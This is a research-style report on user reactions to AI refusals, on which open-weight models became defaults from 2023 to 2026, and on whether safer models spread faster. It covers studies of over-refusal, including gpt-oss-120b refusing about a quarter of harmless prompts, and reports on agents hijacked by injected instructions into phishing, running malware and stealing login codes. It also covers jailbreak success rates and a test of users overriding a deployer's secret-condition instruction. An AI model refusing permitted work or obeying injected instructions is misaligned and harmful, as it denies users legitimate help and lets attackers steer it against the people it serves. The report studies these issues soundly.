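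The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a suggestion of a safer topic, a full answer, or general information without usable detail. Zheng and colleagues call this last type partial compliance. Participants then rated the reply on several measures, including helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and whether they would use the chatbot again.

Participants liked full answers best, even when their imagined purpose was malicious. Partial compliance came second, and lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals, which got the worst ratings. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested another topic rated between partial compliance and flat refusals.

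Partial compliance has a drawback that these ratings may not capture. Nothing in the reply shows that information has been left out, so a person with a good reason for asking may waste time on a vague answer, whereas after a refusal they would have looked elsewhere immediately. A developer could make its model more popular through partial compliance without making it any more useful to the people it wrongly refuses.

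Models seldom respond with partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including the open-weight Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2, and found that they used it less than other kinds of refusal. They also examined six reward models, which score replies during training and so influence how a model learns to respond. These often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked flat refusals highest when the purpose was malicious. Some of what users dislike about refusals may therefore come from how developers train models rather than from safety itself.

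The participants were playing a role and had no real need for an answer. Someone who imagines wanting to destroy evidence may react quite differently from someone who really wants to. Saying they would not use a chatbot again also didn't require participants to give anything up.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often participants saw refusals. Each of the 599 participants read 18 questions with prepared answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, with or without a short explanation. About half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. The refusals used wording like "I'm unable to answer that question," and the explanations cited missing or conflicting information. Because the refusals were unrelated to safety, people might react more strongly to a model that appears to judge them. Chatbot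 Arena voters penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones.

Average satisfaction with an unexplained refusal was about 1.2 on a five-point scale, close to the minimum. An explanation raised it to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Explanations seem to improve satisfaction when a model rarely refuses, but may do little when it refuses often.

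Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They also found the system's other answers no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it always answered. If users respond to safety refusals the same way, a strict model won't earn a reputation for reliability by refusing.

After all 18 replies, Nahar and colleagues' participants rated the system as a whole, including whether they intended to use it again. The groups did not differ significantly, so people can dislike individual refusals without thinking worse of the system. Zheng and colleagues did find that refusals reduced willingness to use a chatbot again, but they asked after every reply, when the refusal was fresh. Asking at the end is closer to how people judge a model they use regularly.

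The experiment does not rule out an effect of refusals on overall opinion. Every group also saw at least seven false answers, which may have mattered more to participants than a few refusals. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. People who strongly dislike uncertainty did rate the system that never refused 0.4 points higher than the systems that refused.

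### Do refusals make people change models?

Many people who leave a conversation after a refusal may take the question to another model. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, the 170 active users used 2.8 chatbots on average, and only 17.6% used just one. The sample was probably more interested in technology than the general public. Still, someone who already uses several chatbots can take a refused question to another one and keep the first as their default for everything else.

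A model that refuses often could therefore lose a particular kind of work without losing its position. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how much users value a good answer and how much they mind a refusal. From these preferences, they calculated the share of users each model would attract. Closed models had better answers and larger shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules on refusals, the closed models could gain a larger share.

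This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how refusals affect model choice, but the market shares are calculated rather than observed. Voters on LMArena pay nothing, don't know which models they are comparing, and don't have to rewrite any software to choose a different model. The results also mainly concern competition between closed and open-weight models, so they don't show whether a permissive open-weight model takes users from a strict one.

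All of these studies look at chatbot users. But developers choose the base model for a derivative, and their choices largely determine which open-weight models become defaults. A developer may never see the refusals that annoy customers, or may see thousands of them in testing. Developers can also train refusals out. A strict base model could therefore be popular with developers even if chatbot users dislike it.

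Kireyev's method could fill part of this gap if a platform such as OpenRouter let researchers use its logs. Researchers could compare customers who sent nearly identical prompts to the same model, some of whom got a refusal by chance, and check which model each customer mainly used a month later. They could then tell whether a refusal led customers to switch models for that one request or to change their usual model. The logs would not cover people who download models and run them privately.

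### How votes could influence adoption

Refusals could affect a model's adoption through public rankings, even if no user ever left the model because of one. Many people choose a model from these rankings, some of which are based on votes. If voters punish refusals, a strict model will rank lower, and people who have never seen it refuse anything may pass it over. No study has tested this whole process, but the votes give a rough idea of how much voters punish refusals.

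In Pasch's adjusted figures, an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raises its chance of losing by 32. Counting a tie as half a win, each refusal lowers the model's score by about 0.35 of a win. If two models are equally good but one refuses an extra 10% of prompts, the stricter model's score against the other falls from 50% to about 46.5%. Chatbot Arena rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the stricter model would be about 24 points behind, which could drop it several places among closely matched models.

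Differences between current models may be much smaller than this. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The same gap of 2.7 percentage points on a voting site's prompts would make a difference of only about six or seven rating points. Refusal rates on riskier prompts are probably higher and may vary more, so the effect depends a lot on what voters ask.

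A small difference in rank could still matter if small leads grow, as they do in Arthur's model. But people who choose models for a company often run their own tests, and they also care about price, licence and size. Ranking operators could weaken the effect by also publishing a version that leaves out every comparison in which a model refused. Readers could then tell whether a model ranks low because its answers are worse or because it refuses more.

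Votes can also influence models before release, because developers train models on people's preferences between answers. Nahar and colleagues warn that this can reward a confident guess over an honest refusal. It could also discourage safety refusals, although the reward models that gave higher scores to flat refusals of malicious requests suggest that developers can train against this. A developer that wants a high rank also has a reason to make its next model refuse less. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. There is no evidence that rankings caused this, and fewer refusals can mean fewer mistaken ones. But if all developers respond to users' dislike of refusals by making their models refuse less, the models will become more alike. Adoption data might then show no advantage for permissive models, even though refusal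 aversion had made every model more permissive.

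## Which open-weight models became defaults, 2023 to 2026

Mistral was the default family of open-weight language models at the end of 2023, Llama was for most of 2024, and Qwen has been since 2025. This quick turnover suggests that lock-in is weak, but in May 2026 the most downloaded model in the most popular size range was still one that Meta had released in July 2024.

How easily users leave a default for other reasons affects how to read any evidence about whether they leave an unsafe one.

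### What each count leaves out

Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They measure adoption by downloads, by derivatives and by token share.

Automated tests inflate download counts, and data cleaning changes them too. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, so some of the recent growth may be noise. They put Llama's downloads at 476 million from late 2023 to March 2026. But Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, count more than 500 million for just two versions of Llama in 2025 alone. Because the counts differ this much, only large gaps between model families are worth taking seriously.

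Small models also get more downloads than large ones. A number such as 8B in a model's name means 8 billion weights. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. A 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one, because it is cheaper to run and programmers often use it in tests. Alibaba releases many small models, which raises Qwen's download total.

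Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads, to leave out abandoned experiments, and exclude copies that were merely converted to another file format. Even so, spam made Qwen look like the most popular base model in June 2024, months before it was. Other counts are looser. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026. It also hosted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. If the total includes those conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

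The token share figures come from OpenRouter, which gave Lambert and Brand data for only the ten most used open models each month. A developer with no model in the top ten therefore has a recorded share of zero, even if it has many customers spread across its models. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so the measure also gives more weight to long texts. A programming agent that reads thousands of lines of code can use as many tokens as hundreds of people asking short questions.

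OpenRouter's customers are unusual as well. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from the platform. Role-play and casual chat often made up over two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic, while programming accounted for 40% to 60% of Qwen's. The records exclude models that organisations run on their own servers, such as a bank running Llama.

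### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

The share of new derivatives shows most clearly how one default replaced another, because it measures what developers chose each month rather than the total since 2023.

| Family | Earlier share | Peak share | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | n/a | 57% (December 2023) | 4% at most |
| Llama | 25% (November 2023) | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

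The French company Mistral took an early lead with Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 followed in September and began to take developers from both Mistral and Meta. In April 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 and Meta released Llama 4, which few people adopted.

When Llama lost its lead depends on the measure. Chinese open models passed American ones in Chatbot Arena's ratings in December 2024. By May 2025, at least 40% of new derivative models were based on Qwen. Meta's token share on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, where zero means that it had no model in the top ten. Qwen's cumulative downloads did not pass Llama's until September 2025.

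In March 2025 American open models had 177 million downloads and Chinese ones 97 million, but by the end of July the Chinese total was larger. That reversal is hard to reconcile with a strong form of lock-in. In Arthur's model, a leader that gets far enough ahead stays ahead forever, but technologies in that model improve only by becoming popular, whereas Alibaba and DeepSeek kept releasing better models. The contest looks more like the one Katz and Shapiro described between two sponsored technologies, where the advantage goes to whichever will be better later.

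Shares of usage on OpenRouter changed even faster. Two DeepSeek models had up to 75.6% of the recorded tokens in June 2025, but the company's share had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had a 27.2% share a month later. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 no open model had more than about a quarter of open-model tokens. People who use hosted models may therefore not have a default in the way that developers of derivative models do.

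Qwen's lead among developers has kept growing. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba said in August 2026 that Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. In its *State of Open Models* report, published at about the same time, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Alibaba's figure also covers other platforms, including its own ModelScope, so the two figures could both be right. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, attributed the 3 billion to Hugging Face, which makes a company's claim look like an independent count.

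The two sources also disagree about the number of Qwen derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* contrasts Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 with Hugging Face's count of 151,448, which is still 4.7 times Llama's total. According to the Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation Research, developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so growth continued between releases.

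Chinese models overtook American ones between 2023 and 2026 as the base for South Korean developers' new releases, according to Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank. It examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Ma (2026) reports the results in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chinese models were the base for 1.2% of new releases in 2023, 22% in 2025 and 49.3% in 2026, while the share built on American models fell from 79.5% in 2023 to 35.9% in 2026.

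Qwen alone was the base for 46.8% of the South Korean models in 2026, followed by Google's Gemma with 14.7% and Llama with 13.8%. South Korean base models together accounted for about 15%. The think tank attributed the appeal of Chinese models to their low cost and wide range. South Korean developers adopted Chinese models later than developers elsewhere, but the Chinese share then more than doubled within a year.

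### Old models that people still download

Llama has lost its lead but is still widely downloaded. Between September 2025 and March 2026 it gained about 150 million downloads, while Qwen gained about four times as many. Interconnects observed at the start of 2026 that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western model family, although Meta had stopped updating it.

Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded models of each size as of 23 May 2026. Among models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came first with 152.4 million downloads, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 133.8 million. Llama-2-7b, from July 2023, was ninth with 31.2 million. This is the version without chat training, which researchers and developers build on, so its downloads don't show how people feel about Llama 2's many refusals.

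These totals include downloads from years ago, which favors older models. Dividing each total by the model's age in months gives an average that can be compared with a recent month's downloads. The recent figures below come from Hugging Face's listings and from aiappdex, which ranks models by their Hugging Face downloads.

| Model | Released | All downloads by May 2026 | Monthly average | Recent month |
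|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 108 million | 8.5 million | 19.1 million (May 2026) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million | 8.8 million (June 2026) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | September 2024 | 68.6 million | 3.4 million | 6.3 million (May 2026) |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 68.3 million | 7.1 million | 4.9 million (June 2026) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | April 2024 | 42 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million (June 2026) |
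| Llama-3.1-405B | July 2024 | 20.6 million | 0.9 million | 0.2 million (June 2026) |

Total downloads can be misleading because they don't show whether a model is still popular. Llama-3.1-405B ranked second among the largest models by total downloads, ahead of DeepSeek-V3, but its monthly downloads had fallen to less than a fifth of their past average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model in the same size class, had 1.41 million monthly downloads in an August Hugging Face listing, about eight times as many as Llama-3.1-405B was getting.

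Some other old models are getting more downloads than usual. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had nearly twice its usual number 20 months after its release, so many people or programs were still fetching a model that Meta had long since moved on from. It may still have been losing share, because downloads across all the models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026.

According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most downloaded models on the site in the first seven months of 2026 was from that year, and 13 dated from 2022. Only one of them was also among the 25 models users had "liked" most. Programs probably make many of the downloads. People seem to pay attention to new models while their software keeps requesting old ones.

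The most striking case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search program can find other sentences with a similar meaning. A company that has processed a million documents with it would have to reprocess them all to switch to a rival, because the two models' numbers aren't comparable. That is a reason not to switch, although many users may simply find the old model good enough.

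A model's continued use alone is weak evidence of lock-in, which requires that users stay even though a rival is better. A company whose two-year-old model sorts customer emails correctly may have no better option, given the time needed to test a replacement. Download counts don't distinguish such a company from one that wants to switch but can't afford to, or one that has forgotten the model is there.

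### Models in scientific papers

Published papers record actual use of a model, so they avoid some of these problems. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. A paper can name a model that wasn't used in the research, so Dunivin trained a classifier to separate use from mention. It was about 89% accurate. Another classifier removed statements that a chatbot had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

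Dunivin then separated papers that use one family of models from papers that use several, since researchers who use a single family have usually picked it as a tool for a job, while those who use several are often comparing them.

| Family | Share of single-family papers, 2026 | Share of multi-family papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
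| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |

OpenAI's closed GPT models are still the most common choice in single-family papers, but their share has fallen from 80.9% in 2023. Qwen is now the default open-weight model and accounts for half of the open-weight choices in these papers. Llama's share of all single-family papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025, a year after its peak in derivatives. Papers come out months after the experiments, so they show changes in model choice late.

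The gap between the two columns roughly shows how much the need for comparison keeps old models in use. Comparative papers use 3.5 families on average, so any family should appear more often in them than in single-family papers. But Mistral appears 15 times as often and Llama nearly 5 times. Very few papers now use Mistral alone, yet an eighth of comparative papers include it, presumably because earlier papers did. DeepSeek appears nearly 9 times as often even though it is not an old model, so comparison with earlier work can't be the only reason. Researchers may want to know how a famous model performs even when it is too large for everyday use.

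The need for comparison seems to slow the decline of a research default without preventing it. Llama's share of multi-family papers fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, and Mistral's fell from 20.6% to 12.1%.

Dunivin also finds that Qwen's rise in science depends heavily on where researchers work. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of the single-family papers from Chinese institutions in 2026, but in only 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models appeared in 18.5% of that second group. So Qwen may be the world's default by total count without being the default in most laboratories outside China. Language, local advice and access to American services could all contribute to the gap, and none has much to do with switching costs.

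### Which users stay

Download and token counts can't show whether the same people stay with a model, because the total can hold steady while new users replace those who leave. Aubakirova and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They group OpenRouter users by the month they started using a model, then check what share of each group uses it again in each later month.

Most groups of users who start using a model in the same month shrink quickly, but a few early groups last much longer. Among people who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40% of each group was still active in the fifth month. That share was much higher than among people who started later. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers.

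Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. In their account, some users have a task that no existing model can do well. They try each new model on it until one fits, then build their software around that model and stop looking. By the time later users arrive, several models can do the task, so those users have less reason to prefer any one of them.

However, the three models with loyal early users are all closed. Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal group, and every group left at about the same rapid rate. DeepSeek's models didn't establish a stable group either, despite their enormous use. In several groups of DeepSeek users, the active share fell and then rose again, for example around the third month after one group started using R1. Some users had evidently left and come back easily, so they were not locked in. They may have tried the alternatives and preferred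 what they had before.

The study may also underestimate loyalty to open-weight models in particular, because customers can leave OpenRouter and keep using the same model. A company whose use of DeepSeek grows may find it cheaper to run the weights itself or to buy from a host directly. In OpenRouter's records, that company looks the same as one that has stopped using the model. Customers of closed models can also go directly to the developer, but they can't run the model on their own machines.

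The reason the early users stayed is also uncertain. People who try a model in its first month may be professionals with a project waiting, while later users may be curious or responding to an advertisement. The early users would then keep using the model longer even if nothing tied them to it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare early and late users with similar tasks and budgets, and see what each group does when a clearly better model for those tasks appears.

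OpenRouter employs three of the study's five authors and earns money when customers use many models through its service. The other two work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, so all five have a commercial interest in the subject. The paper recommends that "builders and investors alike" treat loyal early groups of users as a sign of lasting advantage. It also describes "low switching friction" among open models, and OpenRouter sells easy switching between models.

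These interests could cause bias in different directions, so we can't infer the direction of any overall bias from them. The choice of platform probably matters more, because people who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are likely to switch more than other developers.

### What holds users and what frees them

Users of a hosted open-weight model can switch to another very easily, because the programs that serve these models accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced. The instructions on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page give a single vLLM command for starting the model, and a developer can serve a different model by changing the name in that command. Adapting prompts takes more work, since rewriting and testing them for another model could take days or weeks.

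These users also have frequent reasons to check other models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years. Customers with large bills who don't check for a cheaper model every few months could be wasting most of what they spend.

Developers starting a new derivative are almost as free to choose another base model, since they have no training to repeat. They do have a reason to pick the popular one, because volunteers convert it to every useful format, usually without help from the base model's developer. Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. But volunteer conversions didn't keep developers on Mistral or Llama once better bases appeared, and a popular new model can attract its own volunteers within days.

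Existing derivatives are harder to switch to another model family, because their owners would have to repeat the training and perhaps get approval again from a regulator or client. Llama's licence adds a small additional obstacle. Anyone who distributes a derivative must start its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama", so switching can also mean renaming the product.

Lock-in is probably strongest among companies that already run their own derivatives of a model, but none of the usual measures can confirm it. The share of new derivatives covers only new projects. Llama's share of these began to fall in August 2024, five months before its token share did, although the theory predicted that hosted users would leave first. This doesn't really contradict the theory, because the people who stopped choosing Llama for new projects were not the ones with old Llama derivatives to protect.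 Nobody has published a count of how many companies still run derivatives they made in 2024.

Llama's later record is weak evidence that developers had some attachment to it. From May 2025 to March 2026 it kept about 10% of new derivatives, even though Meta released little in that time. Some of those developers may have been updating older Llama projects with new data, and others may have had training scripts that already worked. But Google's Gemma kept a similar share, so about 10% may simply be normal for a well-known family with decent models.

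Old models also last in software that nobody reviews. A test that downloads Llama-3.2-1B every night will keep doing so until someone edits it, however good the alternatives are. Changing that one line takes little effort, so this is neglect more than lock-in. A changed preset or a removed file would end it immediately, but nobody may ever notice a better model or a safety warning.

Qwen's position is harder to judge because it hasn't faced a serious test. Interconnects predicts that its lead will take a year or more to disappear. But Alibaba has kept releasing capable models in many sizes under a permissive licence, so developers would have good reasons to choose Qwen even if nobody else used it. Developers who move a derivative from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 also have to repeat the training, much as they would if they moved to Gemma. If they do that and still stay with Qwen, the effort of switching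 is unlikely to be the main reason.

A long pause in Qwen's releases would show how much of its lead comes from habit. TNW reports that the Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and that Alibaba wants to charge its heaviest users. Either change could provide this test. If Qwen's share of new derivatives then fell as quickly as Llama's did, its current 69% would reflect the quality of its latest models more than habit.

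Users of hosted models leave a default within months when rivals offer more for the money, so switching costs are a poor explanation if they stay with an unsafe one. Switching costs could still explain why owners of derivatives stay, since they may know about a flaw and dislike it but find it too expensive to start again.

A sudden loss of users after such a flaw should now be easier to see. In August 2026, Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* announced a public dashboard with daily counts of model downloads and derivatives. It will show whether people stop downloading a flawed model, but not whether those who already have it stop using it.

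## Whether safer open-weight models were adopted more

Independent testers have measured how well many open-weight models resist misuse, and download counts or token shares are public for several of the same models. Comparing the two gives a rough check on whether safer models spread faster and whether default models lost users after bad results. DeepSeek is the best case for checking whether users left, because its models were among the most used on OpenRouter when the US government published damaging results about them.

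### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones, of which only OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still answered 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The original R1 tried to hand over two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack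 Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

Users normally can't tell how vulnerable a model is to hijacking, but a government agency had measured DeepSeek's vulnerability and published the results. If developers stay with unsafe models only because they don't know the risk, some of them should have left DeepSeek that autumn.

DeepSeek had grown quickly before the report. CAISI found that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but R1 came out on 20 January, so the count starts before most people had heard of DeepSeek. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model (presumably gpt-oss) received in its first month. Weak safeguards didn't stop DeepSeek from spreading, but its users may not have known about them.

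Some of them could have known before the CAISI report that R1 was easy to misuse. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), another set of independent tests from the same month, cites earlier research in which R1 was even easier to misuse than older models. People who followed safety research may therefore have left before the CAISI report appeared.

Others may have dismissed the results as political because the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Buyers had similar grounds for ignoring Edison's warnings about Westinghouse, his competitor.

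The choice of American models also made the gap look more like a difference between countries than it was. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored 121 models' resistance to jailbreaking out of 100. DeepSeek R1 scored 51.8 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8. They seem to have tested a hosted copy of R1, which may have had extra filters, whereas CAISI ran the downloaded weights. Even so, a DeepSeek user who switched to Llama might not have gained any protection against jailbreaking.

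### Where DeepSeek's token share went

CAISI's report came out while DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter was falling, from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report contributed to the decline.

But the fall began too early for the report to have started it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that DeepSeek's near-monopoly broke up in the middle of 2025, as new models arrived from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and OpenAI, some of which reached large-scale use within weeks. The report may have added to the decline, but the figures for June and January alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

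A model's share can also fall while its use grows. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how quickly AI models lose their market value. If open-model traffic only tripled between June and January, DeepSeek's use would have risen by about 23% even as its share fell by more than half.

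Many of DeepSeek's users on OpenRouter had little reason to worry about the findings, since they mainly used it for role-play and casual chat. Someone writing a story with a chatbot isn't giving it access to an inbox that an attacker could hijack, and may even like a model that is easy to jailbreak.

The largest new share went to Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2-Flash had 27.2% of tokens in January 2026. Price is a much simpler explanation than safety, which could explain the share only if MiMo were safer or users believed it was. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2025), the listing for the model, shows a free version from 14 December 2025 that OpenRouter scheduled to end on 26 January 2026, so people could use the model for free for most of January. Xiaomi's launch announcement, *MiMo-V2-Flash*, promoted the model's coding ability, speed and low running cost, which it put at 2.5% of Claude's.

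Xiaomi's *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report* compared three models across 500 scenarios. MiMo broke safety rules least often, in 15.2% of cases, while the worst model broke them in 25.5%. But MiMo also obstructed users the most, for example by lecturing them or refusing harmless requests. All three models gave usable attack code when a tester asked how someone might turn a browser extension into a phishing tool.

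These results don't show whether people who left DeepSeek for MiMo got a safer model. Xiaomi tested its own product, did not name the rivals and did not specify which version of MiMo it used. The 15.2% can't be compared with CAISI's 94% because the two tests used different requests. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how well MiMo-V2-Flash resists jailbreaking or hijacking.

MiMo's lead didn't last. In one week of February 2026, MiniMax M2.5 came first on OpenRouter with 2.45 trillion tokens, mainly because of programming, according to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026). By June, DeepSeek was again ahead of the other Chinese developers. Its models processed about 3 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 760 billion for Xiaomi's, according to Sacra's market-research report *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. If safety concerns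 had driven people away from DeepSeek, the effect was temporary.

### The success of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the strongest evidence that a cautious model can become popular. Lambert and Brand use their Relative Adoption Metric to compare models of different sizes and ages. The metric divides a model's total downloads a given number of days after release by the total that the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age. A score of 1 means the two totals are equal.

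After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads and the benchmark for its size class was about 1.06 million, which gives a score of 20.3. The benchmark is tenth place in a class with few popular models, so the score overstates its lead over a typical successful rival. By 23 May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the runner-up, Mixtral-8x22B, even though Mixtral had been available for longer.

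OpenAI filtered some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the model's training data, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It then trained the model to refuse many kinds of harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, about 98% to 99% of the model's answers were safe.

OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker with the weights could achieve. These versions did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. The test is weak evidence of how the ordinary model treats users, but it addresses a danger that refusals can't prevent once the weights are public.

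gpt-oss was weaker at following a deploying company's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, users tried to make it say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition. It resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. A company might therefore find gpt-oss harder to control in a product than the jailbreak results would lead it to expect.

Independent tests confirm that it is hard to jailbreak. Deniz and colleagues gave it 91.9 out of 100. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, no jailbreak succeeded against it at its high reasoning setting, and it gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of 120 plainly worded harmful prompts.

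The drawback of this caution is over-refusal. Deniz and colleagues tested models on harmless prompts, many of which looked risky, and gave higher scores to models that refused fewer of them. gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4, refusing roughly one in four, while DeepSeek R1 scored 91.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.0. Deniz and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120b's safety tuning as "aggressive" and group it with Anthropic's cautious closed models.

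gpt-oss-120b succeeded despite over-refusing, which suggests that other attractions can outweigh the harm over-refusal does to adoption. Developers who use the model for programming may rarely see a refusal, and those who do can train it to refuse less. But the success of gpt-oss doesn't show that anyone chose it because it was safer. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and many people would have downloaded them out of curiosity alone.

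Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B, another American model of about the same size as gpt-oss-120b, scored 11.0 on Lambert and Brand's measure after 60 days, compared with 13.7 for gpt-oss-120b. Many developers evidently wanted an American model of roughly this size, and that demand probably explains a good part of the latter's success. gpt-oss-120b could have done nearly as well with weaker safeguards.

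### Qwen against gpt-oss, and against itself

Qwen3.5-122B is a closer match for gpt-oss-120b in size, although it comes from a Chinese company and arrived about six months later. Deniz and colleagues tested both, with higher scores always better:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Resists jailbreaking | 91.9 | 99.2 |
| Handles plainly harmful requests safely | 98.2 | 85.4 |
| Answers harmless requests | 72.4 | 79.0 |
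| Protects private information | 76.9 | 54.1 |

Sixty days after release, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads and Qwen3.5-122B had 3.2 million. Qwen3.5-122B was safer against jailbreaks, but gpt-oss-120b was safer on plainly harmful requests, so whether the safer model was downloaded more depends on which measure is used. Over-refusal can't explain Qwen3.5-122B's lower downloads, because gpt-oss-120b refused more harmless requests.

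Deniz and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b itself to judge some of the answers to harmful requests, which could have biased these scores. But they also scored all the tests with two separate judges and found almost no difference, so this probably doesn't matter much.

Comparing versions of the same Qwen model removes differences in brand and country. *FlagEval Findings Report* found that 63.5% of jailbreaks succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B when it reasoned before answering, but only 12.5% succeeded against the version released in July 2025. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), another independent test, found a similar rate of 8.8% for an instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B.

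If developers cared a lot about this improvement, they probably would have switched quickly to the July version. By May 2026, the original had 4.4 million downloads, and a compressed copy of the July version had 3.5 million. The uncompressed July version did not make the top ten for its size, so it had at most about 3.5 million more. The July version's total could therefore be lower than the original's or well above it, and the original had been available for about three months longer. The July version was also newer and generally more capable, so even a clear lead in downloads would not show that developers chose it for safety.

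Qwen's history gives stronger evidence about whether people chose models for their safety. Its share of new derivatives rose almost continuously to 69% in February 2026, even though its versions differed greatly in how well they resisted jailbreaking. Alibaba released the highly resistant Qwen3.5 only that month, when Qwen was already the default. Qwen therefore rose despite some versions' bad jailbreak scores, and good scores can't have caused its rise.

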